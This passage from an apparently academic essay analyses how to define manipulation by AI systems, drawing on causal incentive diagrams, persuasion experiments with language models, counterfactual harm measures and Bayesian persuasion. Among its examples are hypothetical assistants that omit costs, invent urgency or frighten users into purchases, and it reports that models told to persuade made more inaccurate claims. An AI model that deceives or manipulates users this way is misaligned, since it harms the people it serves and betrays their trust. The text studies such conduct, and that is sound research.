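A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's belief lies on such a path. The assistant would also benefit from controlling the supplier's price, because a lower price would bring in more commission, but no message to the user can change that price, so it is not on such a path.

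The full definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the reward, X the variable, and X_d the value that X would have had if the system had made some other decision d. Given what the system observes, it has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every policy that maximises its expected reward,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

Suppose the user has a 60% chance of switching if she sees the calculation and a 5% chance if the assistant sends nothing. Sending the calculation is the best choice, with an expected commission of 0.6 × £40 = £24. If the assistant still sent it but the user's belief stayed as it would have been without any message, the expected commission would fall to 0.05 × £40 = £2. The two figures differ, so the assistant has an incentive to change her belief.

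The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If this user would never switch supplier, whatever she believed, both figures would be zero and there would be no incentive, but the arrows would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that anyone who uses them must already know what affects what.

### Incentives without manipulation, and the reverse

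None of these calculations depends on whether the message is true. If the user believed an invented saving of £120 just as firmly, the results would still be £24 and £2. A definition that counts all incentivised influence as manipulation therefore includes an honest message as well as a false one.

It also covers the mathematics tutor mentioned earlier, if the tutor's reward depends on how well pupils answer test questions. The path runs from the exercise the tutor sets, through the pupil's understanding and then her answers, to the reward. Yet, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person can meaningfully consent to such influence by asking a system to help her learn.

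Kenton and colleagues' definition handles both cases better. Besides a benefit to the system, it requires that the system bypass someone's deliberation, create a faulty mental state or apply pressure, and neither the assistant nor the tutor has done any of these.

Everitt and colleagues aim to help designers find and remove unwanted incentives. They do not propose that an incentive amounts to manipulation. In their example, a recommender rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions, perhaps by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from a user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward, but the recommender would still have an incentive to show posts the user likes.

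The same repair would defeat the purpose of the tariff assistant. The user does not know about the cheaper tariff before she sees any message, so a model of her original beliefs would predict a 5% chance of switching whatever the assistant displayed. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by either misleading or informing her. Removing the incentive to change a user's beliefs makes sense for a system meant to serve her existing tastes, but much less sense for one meant to tell her something new.

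Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Suppose a developer trains another assistant only to predict the next words in old sales transcripts, then runs it for a flat fee. It falsely tells a customer that only two places remain at this price, because salesmen in the transcripts often said so. Her belief affects neither the training score nor the fee, so there is no incentive to change it. A definition that requires an incentive would exclude this output, yet most people would recognise the false urgency as a manipulative sales tactic. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulative text is hard to filter out of training data because manipulation can be subtle.

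### One message from two policies

Suppose that two assistants send the tariff user the same correct calculation and disclose the same commission. They would have acted differently if the new tariff had carried a standing charge £200 a year higher. The cheaper units would still have saved her £120, but she would have paid £80 more overall. The even-handed assistant would have advised her to stay on her current tariff, while the sales-driven assistant would have told her about the £120 and left out the standing charge.

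| What switching would do | Even-handed assistant | Sales-driven assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Save her £120 a year | Shows the correct saving | Shows the correct saving |
| Cost her £80 a year | Advises her to stay | Shows a £120 saving and omits the standing charge |

A definition based only on the message must classify the two assistants the same way in the case that actually occurred. That result has some merit, because the user got a true calculation that she could check, and she acted on a good reason. If she did check it, her reasons were just as good whatever the sales-driven assistant would have output in other circumstances.

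But many users do not check, and for them the policy determines how strong the message is as evidence. Suppose switching would save half of all users £120 and cost the other half £80. A user who knows the assistant follows the even-handed policy can be certain that switching is worthwhile when it claims a saving. The sales-driven assistant tells everyone they would save, so a user who cannot see the standing charge should still think there is a 50% chance that switching would save her money.

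Across 1,000 such users, if everyone follows the advice, the even-handed assistant produces 500 switches and £20,000 in commission, while the sales-driven assistant produces 1,000 switches and £40,000. The diagram was not enough to classify the message, but this comparison shows that the commission favours the sales-driven policy. The supplier could instead pay the assistant a third of whatever each user saves and deduct a third of whatever she loses. The even-handed policy would still earn £20,000, but the sales-driven one would earn only about £6,700. The diagram would still contain the path through the user's belief, so the assistant would still have an incentive to change that belief, but no longer an incentive to mislead her.

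The difference between the assistants is one of reason-tracking, as it was between the two shop assistants selling warranties. A test for it has three steps:

1. Identify the user's reasons and the action they support. Here, a saving supports switching and a loss supports staying.
2. Change those reasons while keeping everything else fixed, including the commission and how easily she is persuaded, and run the system again.
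3. Check whether the action that the system steers her towards changes with her reasons.

The third step concerns the action because a change of wording isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in at least one situation. They use this idea to study problems such as unfair treatment by race, but it could also apply here. By that standard, the sales-driven assistant responds to the user's reasons too, since when the tariff is more expensive, it drops the standing charge from its message and finds another way to get her to switch.

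This test suits software because a developer can copy an assistant, change the tariff and run it a thousand times, which is impossible with a salesman. An assistant that fails the test is unreliable but not necessarily manipulative, since it might recommend a more expensive tariff by mistake if its price list is out of date. For Gorin, the failure must also be deliberate. A formal definition of intent might cover this requirement, and an investigator could also check whether the errors consistently increase the commission.

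If a website shows every visitor the same accurate price table, a tester should apply the third step to what users end up doing, just as for the drug poster.

So manipulation, understood as a failure to track reasons, is a property of the policy, and a single transcript is not enough to determine whether it occurred. It is harder to say whether the sales-driven assistant manipulated this particular user. Klenk's carelessness account suggests that it did, because the assistant chose the message for its effect. On Kenton and colleagues' account it did not, unless the user also believed that the assistant would have warned her off a bad deal. That belief would be false, and the disclosure of the commission would not have corrected it, because the even-handed assistant earns the same £40.

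### Arguments the speaker does not care about

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a similar case, called Election, in which the influencer is human. Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture while arguing for his platform, though he is very sceptical about God and the truth of Scripture. Some listeners conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones manipulated these voters. But Jones did not bypass their reason, because his plan depended on their ability to see an apparent reason to vote for him and to draw the inference he wanted.

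Gorin anticipates the reply that Jones subverted voters' reason, because he meant them to vote in a way they probably would not have if better informed. Noggle's account supports a similar reply, since Jones tried to make voters falsely believe that he shared their faith. These replies seem to defend accounts based on subversion or trickery successfully, but Election still shows that manipulation need not bypass reason.

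One could also defend Jones on the grounds that a politician in a divided country has to appeal to values he doesn't hold, and that a believer can assess a scriptural argument for a policy whoever makes it. If Jones had said openly that he was not religious but thought Scripture supported his plan, the charge of manipulation would be much weaker. The original case seems manipulative because Jones gives a false impression of himself, which a speaker can avoid doing even if he doesn't accept every reason he offers.

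Gorin therefore turns to cases in which the influencer relies on good arguments. In one, James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence, intending him to take his own life, and Jacques does. James has not interfered with Jacques's ability to reflect. A defender of the subversion view can answer that James exploited Jacques's existing, mistaken belief that atheism is a reason for suicide, but that reply requires an objective standard for which reasons are good.

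Gorin's case Trust Me leaves out the mistaken belief. A speaker plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks each piece of advice was manipulative, even though the listener reasoned well, formed true beliefs and had good grounds for trusting him.

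There are at least two ways to resist this conclusion. Belohrad holds that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. On this view, the listener was deceived about why she was getting the advice, so the case does not show that manipulation can occur without trickery. Alternatively, one might say that the speaker was only preparing to manipulate her, as someone who buys a crowbar might only be preparing for a burglary.

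Trust Me also shows a weakness in the test for reason-tracking. During the two months, the speaker's advice would change if the listener's reasons changed, because he would lose her trust by giving bad advice. A tester who sampled only that period would pass him. But a policy covers every situation, including the one in which the lie becomes useful, so the test has to include situations where the influencer would gain by abandoning good advice.

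In another of Gorin's cases, a candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins, though most of her voters oppose her environmental plans. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so the voters acted on good reasons. But they were also choosing a president, and her real priority was relevant to that choice. If she concealed it, a trickery account can explain the manipulation. If she was open about it, many people would probably call her campaign ordinary politics. The case for manipulation through good arguments alone is therefore less secure than Gorin suggests. He does show, however, that an argument's soundness alone does not rule out manipulation.

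### Persuasion by volume of fact

Large experiments on political persuasion bear on whether a developer can treat factual argument as safe and watch only for emotional appeals and pressure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models talked with participants about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

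The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Some described techniques such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values, while a basic instruction only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to present facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

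A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell in several of the most persuasive conditions. When OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of the claims it made were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points. The models made about 22 checkable claims in each of these conversations, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

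One part of the study resembles the sales-driven assistant. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores possible outputs, to predict how far each reply would shift a participant's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The score did not measure accuracy. With the open-source models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

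The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. They think it more likely that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing more claims. This suggests that a persuasive system could be accurate. But the selection method would still favour a false claim over a true one if the false one was predicted to shift opinion more.

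In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. The models were instructed to provide information. Their opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and competed for cash. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

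The models' advantage seems to come largely from speed and quantity. When the researchers restricted the models to messages of human length, sent at human speed, they did no better than coached debaters. The restriction cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. That result is a correlation between averages, and the restriction changed message length and speed as well as the number of claims, so neither isolates the effect of a single fact.

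More important for the definition of rational persuasion, participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

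The tariff user could check one multiplication against her bill. In a conversation of the median length, 14 minutes, someone who receives 37 claims has about 23 seconds for each, including reading and replying. She has little chance to check them, so a message can take the form of an argument without working as one.

The experiments do not show that she was manipulated, either. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for the effect of making many claims. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing them. The first two explanations are compatible with good reasoning, while the third is closer to what philosophers mean by bypassing reason. The data are not enough to distinguish among the three.

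In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect among returning participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the models had merely overwhelmed their listeners, one might expect their influence to fade faster than the human persuaders' did. It did not, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is only weak evidence of how participants treated the claims.

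These results give reason to scrutinize factual arguments, but not to suspect every one that persuades. They also do not test reason-tracking, because the researchers chose in advance which position each model would defend. To test whether a deployed assistant tracks its users' reasons, a developer would have to let it choose its own recommendation, change the facts so that a different recommendation became correct, and check both the new recommendation and the accuracy of the claims supporting it.

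## Manipulation that benefits its target or leaves welfare unchanged

The sales-driven tariff assistant cost some of its users £80 a year, so a definition based on harm could at least cover their cases. Manipulation is harder to identify with such a definition when the target gains.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of losing £5,000 to a flood this year and can insure against the whole loss for £300. She thinks the chance is about 2%, which would make the cover worth only £100, so she does not plan to buy it. An assistant could tell her the correct figure, from which she could work out that the cover is worth £500. Instead, it sends her vivid, true stories about flooded families until she is so frightened that she would pay £1,500. She buys the policy and is £200 better off on average. If the premium were £500, she would still buy it, and on average she would be no better or worse off.

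Many people would say that the assistant manipulated her at either price. Trickery accounts with an objective standard support this judgment, because the stories produced more fear than a 10% risk warrants. She has suffered a process harm, a wrong done to a person's reasoning by the way someone influences them, but no outcome harm, a bad result that may follow from that influence. Google DeepMind's researchers measure the two harms separately, while the EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

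### Harm and benefit in pounds

On the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Let a be the agent's action, ā a default action to compare it with, x the circumstances that the agent cannot affect, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility. The harm is

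h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" sets the difference to zero when she would have been worse off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

This measure can distinguish actions with identical success rates. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the second kills some people who would have lived without it. With utility 1 for survival and 0 for death, the second treatment's expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the first's is zero.

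In the insurance example, we measure utility in money, and by default the assistant sends nothing and the user stays uninsured. Insurance does not affect whether the river floods, so once we know whether there was a flood, we also know how much money she would have had without cover.

| | Chance | Uninsured | Insured for £300 | Effect of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 10% | −£5,000 | −£300 | £4,700 of benefit |
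| No flood | 90% | £0 | −£300 | £300 of harm |

The expected harm is 0.9 × £300 = £270 and the expected benefit is 0.1 × £4,700 = £470. The difference is the expected gain of £200. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility. At a premium of £500, the expected harm and benefit are both £450.

If the assistant had given her the correct figure and she had bought the same policy, every number in the table would be the same. The two treatments differed in which patients died, but here, with or without a flood, the user ends up with the same amount of money whether the assistant frightened her or advised her honestly. A measure of outcomes alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

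Giving harm more weight does not help. Richens and colleagues propose that a cautious system subtract λ times the harm from the person's utility, where λ is the system's degree of harm aversion. Buying insurance is then worth £200 − λ × £270, which is negative once λ exceeds about 0.74. For a drug-dosing problem, they try λ values of 10 and 100. A system with either value would not recommend this insurance policy to anyone, by any method, because insurance harms everyone who pays for it and never makes a claim.

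They also define a version of harm that follows only chosen causal paths, for cases such as a thief who takes a man's golf clubs moments before another thief would have. The first thief leaves him no worse off overall, but she does harm him if we hold the other thief's behaviour fixed. We could similarly isolate the path from the assistant's message, through the user's fear, to the purchase. The stories work through that path, and if we suppose that the correct figure does not, this version distinguishes the two. But the fear still brings the user £470 of benefit against £270 of harm, so it does her good overall. To call the stories manipulative, we would have to object to the path itself, and nothing in the formula justifies that objection.

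A defender of welfare measures might also count the unpleasantness of the fear. If a frightened week is as bad for her as losing £250, the stories leave her £50 worse off at the £300 premium, and at £500 even slight anxiety makes the total negative. Counting fear is reasonable, but honest news about a flood can be frightening too. It also would not help detect manipulation by an assistant that sold her the same policy through flattery, since she might enjoy the flattery and end up even better off.

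### Compared with what?

So far, telling the stories has been compared with saying nothing. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which the practitioner chooses as part of specifying the question. In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the default is that he gets no clubs, and she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and she has harmed him by not doing so. Bob gets no clubs in either case, so whether Alice harmed him depends on what she owed him.

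Suppose the assistant's obligations as an insurance adviser included telling the user about an identical policy for £250. Compared with that default, the £300 policy costs her £50 more whether or not there is a flood, so the harm is £50 and the benefit is zero. She seems to have a fair complaint against the assistant, but it would be equally fair if the assistant had recommended the £300 policy with a calm and accurate calculation.

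Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below the default and another action would have left them better off. If the insurance buyer's default is her full savings, the premium harms her in every year without a flood, but if it is her savings minus the £500 that the cover is worth, the premium never harms her. Applying the definition therefore still requires a decision about what she was entitled to expect.

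When AI researchers apply the same idea to beliefs and preferences, the baseline becomes a state of mind, most simply the person's initial one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) includes this baseline as a "very crude" first proposal, under which any departure from a user's initial preferences is potentially a problem. If we extend the proposal to beliefs, it protects her existing opinion just because she already holds it. The assistant that corrects her estimate of the flood risk from 2% to 10% has then caused a suspect change, while one that leaves her mistaken has not.

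Their other proposal is to compare a user's preferences with "natural preference shifts", or how her preferences would have developed without interference from the system. Ideally, they would model a user who had access to all content, could take it all in and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so they model one who receives random recommendations instead. They measure how much less the original user would have valued the items she chose if her preferences had developed under random recommendations.

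Carroll and colleagues tested both baselines on simulated users. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but −1.09 when the researchers judged the same choices by users' natural preferences, the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. When the researchers also rewarded the recommender for doing well by users' initial and natural preferences, engagement fell to 5.28 and the natural-preference score rose to 4.57. So a designer can train a system to stay near a baseline, at least in a simulation where the researchers designed the users so that manipulating them would increase engagement. The researchers say they cannot guarantee the same result with real people.

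The experiment does not show that the baseline is good. Random recommendations also moved the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-trained systems. If those preferences were political, the designer would be treating a drift towards one side as safe.

In the insurance example, the ideal and its substitute give different results even for honest advice. A user who knew everything would know that the risk was 10% and would buy the policy, so correcting the actual user's belief moves her closer to the ideal. A user who saw random content would probably learn nothing about her own street and keep her estimate near 2%, so the same correction counts as a departure from the substitute. Preferring the ideal assumes that better-informed preferences have more authority, which is plausible but is a view about what is good for people.

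In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to avoid ranking states of mind. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if a suitable reward for it is hard to write and deliberate influence on it can easily do damage. A person's political beliefs might qualify, since there may be no ethical ranking of them, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. The researchers train the system to pursue only the reward that does not come through the delicate state.

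Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, but only 1 point by a long path because the ice cream melts before it arrives. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues make the person's position "delicate", so their agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

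If a designer made the customer's fear delicate, an insurance assistant paid by commission would calculate its reward as if the stories left her fear at its natural level. Frightening her would no longer increase that reward, but telling her the true risk would, because that works through her belief. This method separates the two routes, which a measure of her finances could not do, because the designer has already decided that an assistant may use a customer's beliefs to make a sale but not her fear. If the designer made her belief about the risk delicate as well, honest advice would not increase the reward either, as happened when we removed the tariff assistant's incentive to change beliefs. The designer must also set the natural level of fear, and someone who lives beside a river and feels no fear may need a little more.

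In their 2023 survey of the four axes, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both methods hide value judgements in design choices of this kind. Removing an incentive also has limits, since an assistant with nothing to gain from frightening people might still frighten them. Farquhar and colleagues' method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. In their simulation of a recommender, users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

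### Good results and bad reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers argue that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it harms its target. That view would imply that manipulating someone for her own good could never be wrong to any degree, which most people find implausible. People who object to paternalistic nudges, for instance, usually know that the nudges are meant to help.

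The insurance example isolates this intuition because both routes have the same result. Anyone who thinks it would have been better for the assistant to make the sale with the correct figure believes that something besides the outcome counts against the stories. Philosophers call an act pro tanto wrong if there is a moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. One can hold that frightening her was pro tanto wrong but justified to save her from a ruinous flood.

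Someone who thinks that only harm matters could reply that we are suspicious of the stories because frightening people usually goes badly. The stories made the buyer willing to pay up to £1,500, as if the risk were 30%. She would still have bought the policy at £1,000, and lost £500 on average, so frightening her was dangerous even though it turned out well. This reply explains a good deal, but it does not work for a benevolent assistant that frightens users only when the premium is below £500. Its users never lose on average, yet many people would still object to how it treats them.

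The benevolent assistant also passes the reason-tracking test from the tariff case. If the premium rose to £1,000, the user would no longer have a reason to buy, and the assistant would stop steering her towards the policy. Its recommendation tracks her reasons, but her fear does not. Gorin's fuller account of good persuasion handles the case better. It requires the influencer's means to point to the reasons and the target to act on them, and stories about other families are very weak evidence of how likely a flood is on her street or whether £300 is a good price. To catch this assistant, a tester would have to change the premium, keep the stories the same, and see whether the user still bought.

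Barnhill's clause on self-interest covers some of these cases. It requires that the target's shortfall is typically not in her interest, or likely not to be in the present context. The user's fear is in her interest here, because it gets her a good policy. But people who overestimate a danger threefold will typically overpay to avoid it, so her fear meets the "typically" condition and the definition still counts frightening her as manipulation. This result depends on which group of cases settles what is typical. If most people in flood zones underestimate the risk as badly as she did, extra fear may typically help them, and the clause would then exclude the same messages.

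Renzo's account covers people who do the right thing for the wrong reason, so it does not depend on statistics of this kind. The user had a good reason to buy, the expected gain of £200, but she bought out of fear. The £1,000 premium again helps to tell these motives apart, because someone acting on the expected gain would decline at that price and she would still buy. If the stories had instead prompted her to look up the flood risk and calculate the expected gain, she would have acted on the right reason and, on this account, would not have been manipulated, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

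Renzo holds that manipulation is wrong partly because it uses someone as a means, so he has to explain how this applies when the manipulator only wants to help. He argues that a paternalistic manipulator makes the target's happiness his own end and then imposes that end on her, when she should be free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Renzo objects to using a person's own decision-making to carry out someone else's plan, so his objection applies to the insurance user even though she could have closed the app at any time. The plan depended on her remaining able to choose.

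His reply is harder to apply when the target has already chosen the goal herself. In an example from the encyclopedia, Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems to be supporting her choice rather than replacing it. Many people would say he did nothing wrong on balance, though it would have been better to help her in some other way.

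The insurance user could be in a similar position. Suppose she worked out the figures in January and resolved to keep the policy all year, but in March she wants to cancel it and spend the refund on a concert. If the assistant frightens her into keeping it, the initial-state baseline gives opposite results depending on whether her initial state is January's resolution or March's temptation. Choosing January assumes that her calmer judgment better represents what she wants, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The case would be easier if in January she had asked the assistant to frighten her if she wavered. She would then have agreed to the method as well as the goal, which Tonya never did.

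### Counting lost autonomy as a harm

Carroll and colleagues mention a way to keep harm in the definition. One could argue that even beneficial manipulation is often harmful because it overrides the person's autonomy or rational deliberation. Her utility in the formula would then be lower whenever an influence damages her ability to decide for herself.

Suppose that the loss of autonomy is as bad for the user as losing £250. When the assistant frightens her into buying at £300, she is £550 worse off than the default if there is no flood and £4,450 better off if there is one. The expected harm rises from £270 to £495 and the expected benefit falls from £470 to £445, so being frightened into buying leaves her £50 worse off on balance. Honest advice still leaves her £200 better off. At the £500 premium, where welfare was otherwise unchanged, any loss of autonomy makes the fright harmful. The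 repair also covers the flatterer and the benevolent assistant.

But the flood risk, the premium and her bank balance give us no reason to subtract £250 for the stories and nothing for the correct figure. To use the formula, we must already have an account of which influences damage autonomy, but a definition of manipulation was supposed to give us that account. Once we have it, we can classify the two assistants without the formula. The £250 then measures only how serious the damage was, which may matter a great deal to a court or a regulator setting a penalty.

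This account is disputed. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation does not generally undermine autonomy, because the manipulator leaves the choice to the target and usually relies on her making it. She also argued that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, since some of it is benign or even valuable, as in the pursuit of romantic love. On Buss's view, the right deduction for the frightened user might be zero. A possible reply, suggested in the encyclopedia, is that faulty beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve their chosen ends, which is a loss of autonomy in one sense. That reply works for someone who buys a useless policy, but not obviously for this user, who wanted protection at a sensible price and got it. To count a loss in this case, we have to look at how the user reached her decision, which leads back to bypassing, reason-tracking and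 the other ideas that philosophers use to define manipulation directly.

Manipulation can also increase its target's autonomy. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and makes her better at critical reflection. If we add up her autonomy over time, the gain may be larger than the loss, and the manipulation will again count as a benefit under the measure. A defender of the measure can accept this and say that the teacher's act was pro tanto wrong because of the temporary loss, but justified by the overall gain. Others believe it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it. They need to treat autonomy as a limit on what the teacher may do, because if it is only a quantity added to the student's welfare, a large enough gain in autonomy can always outweigh the loss.

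## Selecting which true facts to show

The insurance assistant steered its user with frightening stories when it could have given her the correct figure. An influencer can also steer someone using only correct figures, by choosing which ones she sees. In the best-known economic model of this, the target reasons perfectly and knows what the influencer is doing, but the influencer still gets what he wants twice as often as he would if she knew the whole truth.

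### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

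He cannot lie. The law requires him to report the full result of his investigation, and the judge knows how he designed it. But he chooses the design, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. Suppose his investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction q of innocent ones. After that result, the judge's probability of guilt is

P(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

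This stays at 0.5 or above as long as q is no more than 3/7, so the prosecutor picks 3/7. Here is what happens to 1,000 defendants, 300 of them guilty:

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| The prosecutor's | 600 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

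The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. Bayes' rule allows this because it only requires that her probabilities of guilt after the investigation average out to the 30% she started with. They do, because she ends at 50% in 600 of every 1,000 cases and at zero in the other 400. The prosecutor benefits because she convicts once the probability reaches 50%. He brings as many cases as possible up to that point, and the average stays at 30% because she becomes certain of innocence in the rest. Those cases do not hurt him, since she would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

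The judge gains nothing from all this evidence because the prosecutor raises q as far as he can while she still convicts. If q were 0.4, she would be right 72% of the time and would strictly prefer to convict after a "guilty" result. The prosecutor could then raise q slightly, so that the test returned "guilty" for a few more innocent people, and she would still convict.

### Is the judge a victim of manipulation?

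Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether persuasion can still work on someone who understands that the sender acts "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". The prosecutor's persuasion in their example would not count as manipulation under most of the definitions discussed so far. He exploits no cognitive bias, because the judge has none, and he conceals nothing, because he arranges not to learn the facts that would hurt his case. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition for language agents, he benefits from the judge's response, but he does not bypass her deliberation, pressure her or give her a faulty belief. Her belief is not faulty because, when she thinks there is a 50% chance of guilt, half of such defendants are guilty.

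The prosecutor also passes a harm test if we compare his investigation with no investigation. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, the judge's expected harm is 0.3, from the innocent people she now convicts, and her expected benefit is 0.3, from the guilty people she no longer acquits. Compared with full disclosure, she loses 30 correct verdicts in every 100, so whether he harmed her depends on what he owed her. The 300 innocent people in prison have a much stronger complaint, but they fall outside a definition based on harm to the target, because the person he influenced was the judge.

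Klenk's carelessness account does not clearly count the prosecutor as manipulative. He chose his method for its effect, which suggests carelessness, but he would have picked a different investigation if this one had revealed nothing, because it would have won him no convictions. When the target is rational, even a cynical influencer has to care whether his method reveals reasons. Only Gorin's account clearly counts the prosecutor as manipulative, because he wants a conviction whatever the facts are, so his motive does not rest on reasons that he believes support convicting.

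A variant in which the judge moves first is relevant to Gorin's suspicion. Suppose she announces that she will convict only on the strength of an investigation that never returns "guilty" for an innocent person. The prosecutor's best response is then to reveal the truth, which gets him 300 convictions instead of none, and she is right every time. Her reasoning is no better than before, and the only change is that she now sets the terms instead of the prosecutor.

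*Information Bargaining* (2025) reports experiments on this point with language models in place of people. The researchers screened five models for agreement with published theory, and the two that passed behaved in long-term persuasion games much as they did in bargaining games. The researchers conclude that the sender's dominance comes partly from proposing first, not only from having private information. If that is right, the judge's complaint resembles that of someone who did badly in a bargain. She may also think that a prosecutor owes the court an honest attempt to find the truth. Both complaints are serious, but neither is that her reasoning was damaged.

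*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the model, meaning wording that shifts the target's starting belief but does not vary with the facts. In the paper's example, a clothing brand's slogan is framing because it is the same for a whole product line, while the brand's discounts differ between products and so carry information about each. In the courtroom case, suppose an ominous opening speech raises the judge's starting probability of guilt to 40%, though still only 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can now let his test flag two thirds of innocent defendants. The judge convicts 767 people out of 1,000 and is right about only 533 of the 1,000, so she would have done better with no investigation. She also believes that each person she convicts has a 50% chance of being guilty, but the true figure is 39%. The speech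 causes this mistaken belief. The design of the evidence serves the same aim but would not give her a mistaken belief on its own.

### A seller with two trials

Knowing how the prosecutor designed his investigation protects the judge. Most people who read an advertisement or ask a chatbot for advice do not know how the facts they see were selected.

Suppose a seller has a drug with a 50% chance of working. A clinical trial succeeds with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.4 if it does not. The seller runs two trials. If at least one succeeds, he shows the buyer a complete and accurate record of one success and does not mention the other trial.

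A naive buyer assumes that there was only one trial, so she calculates

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67

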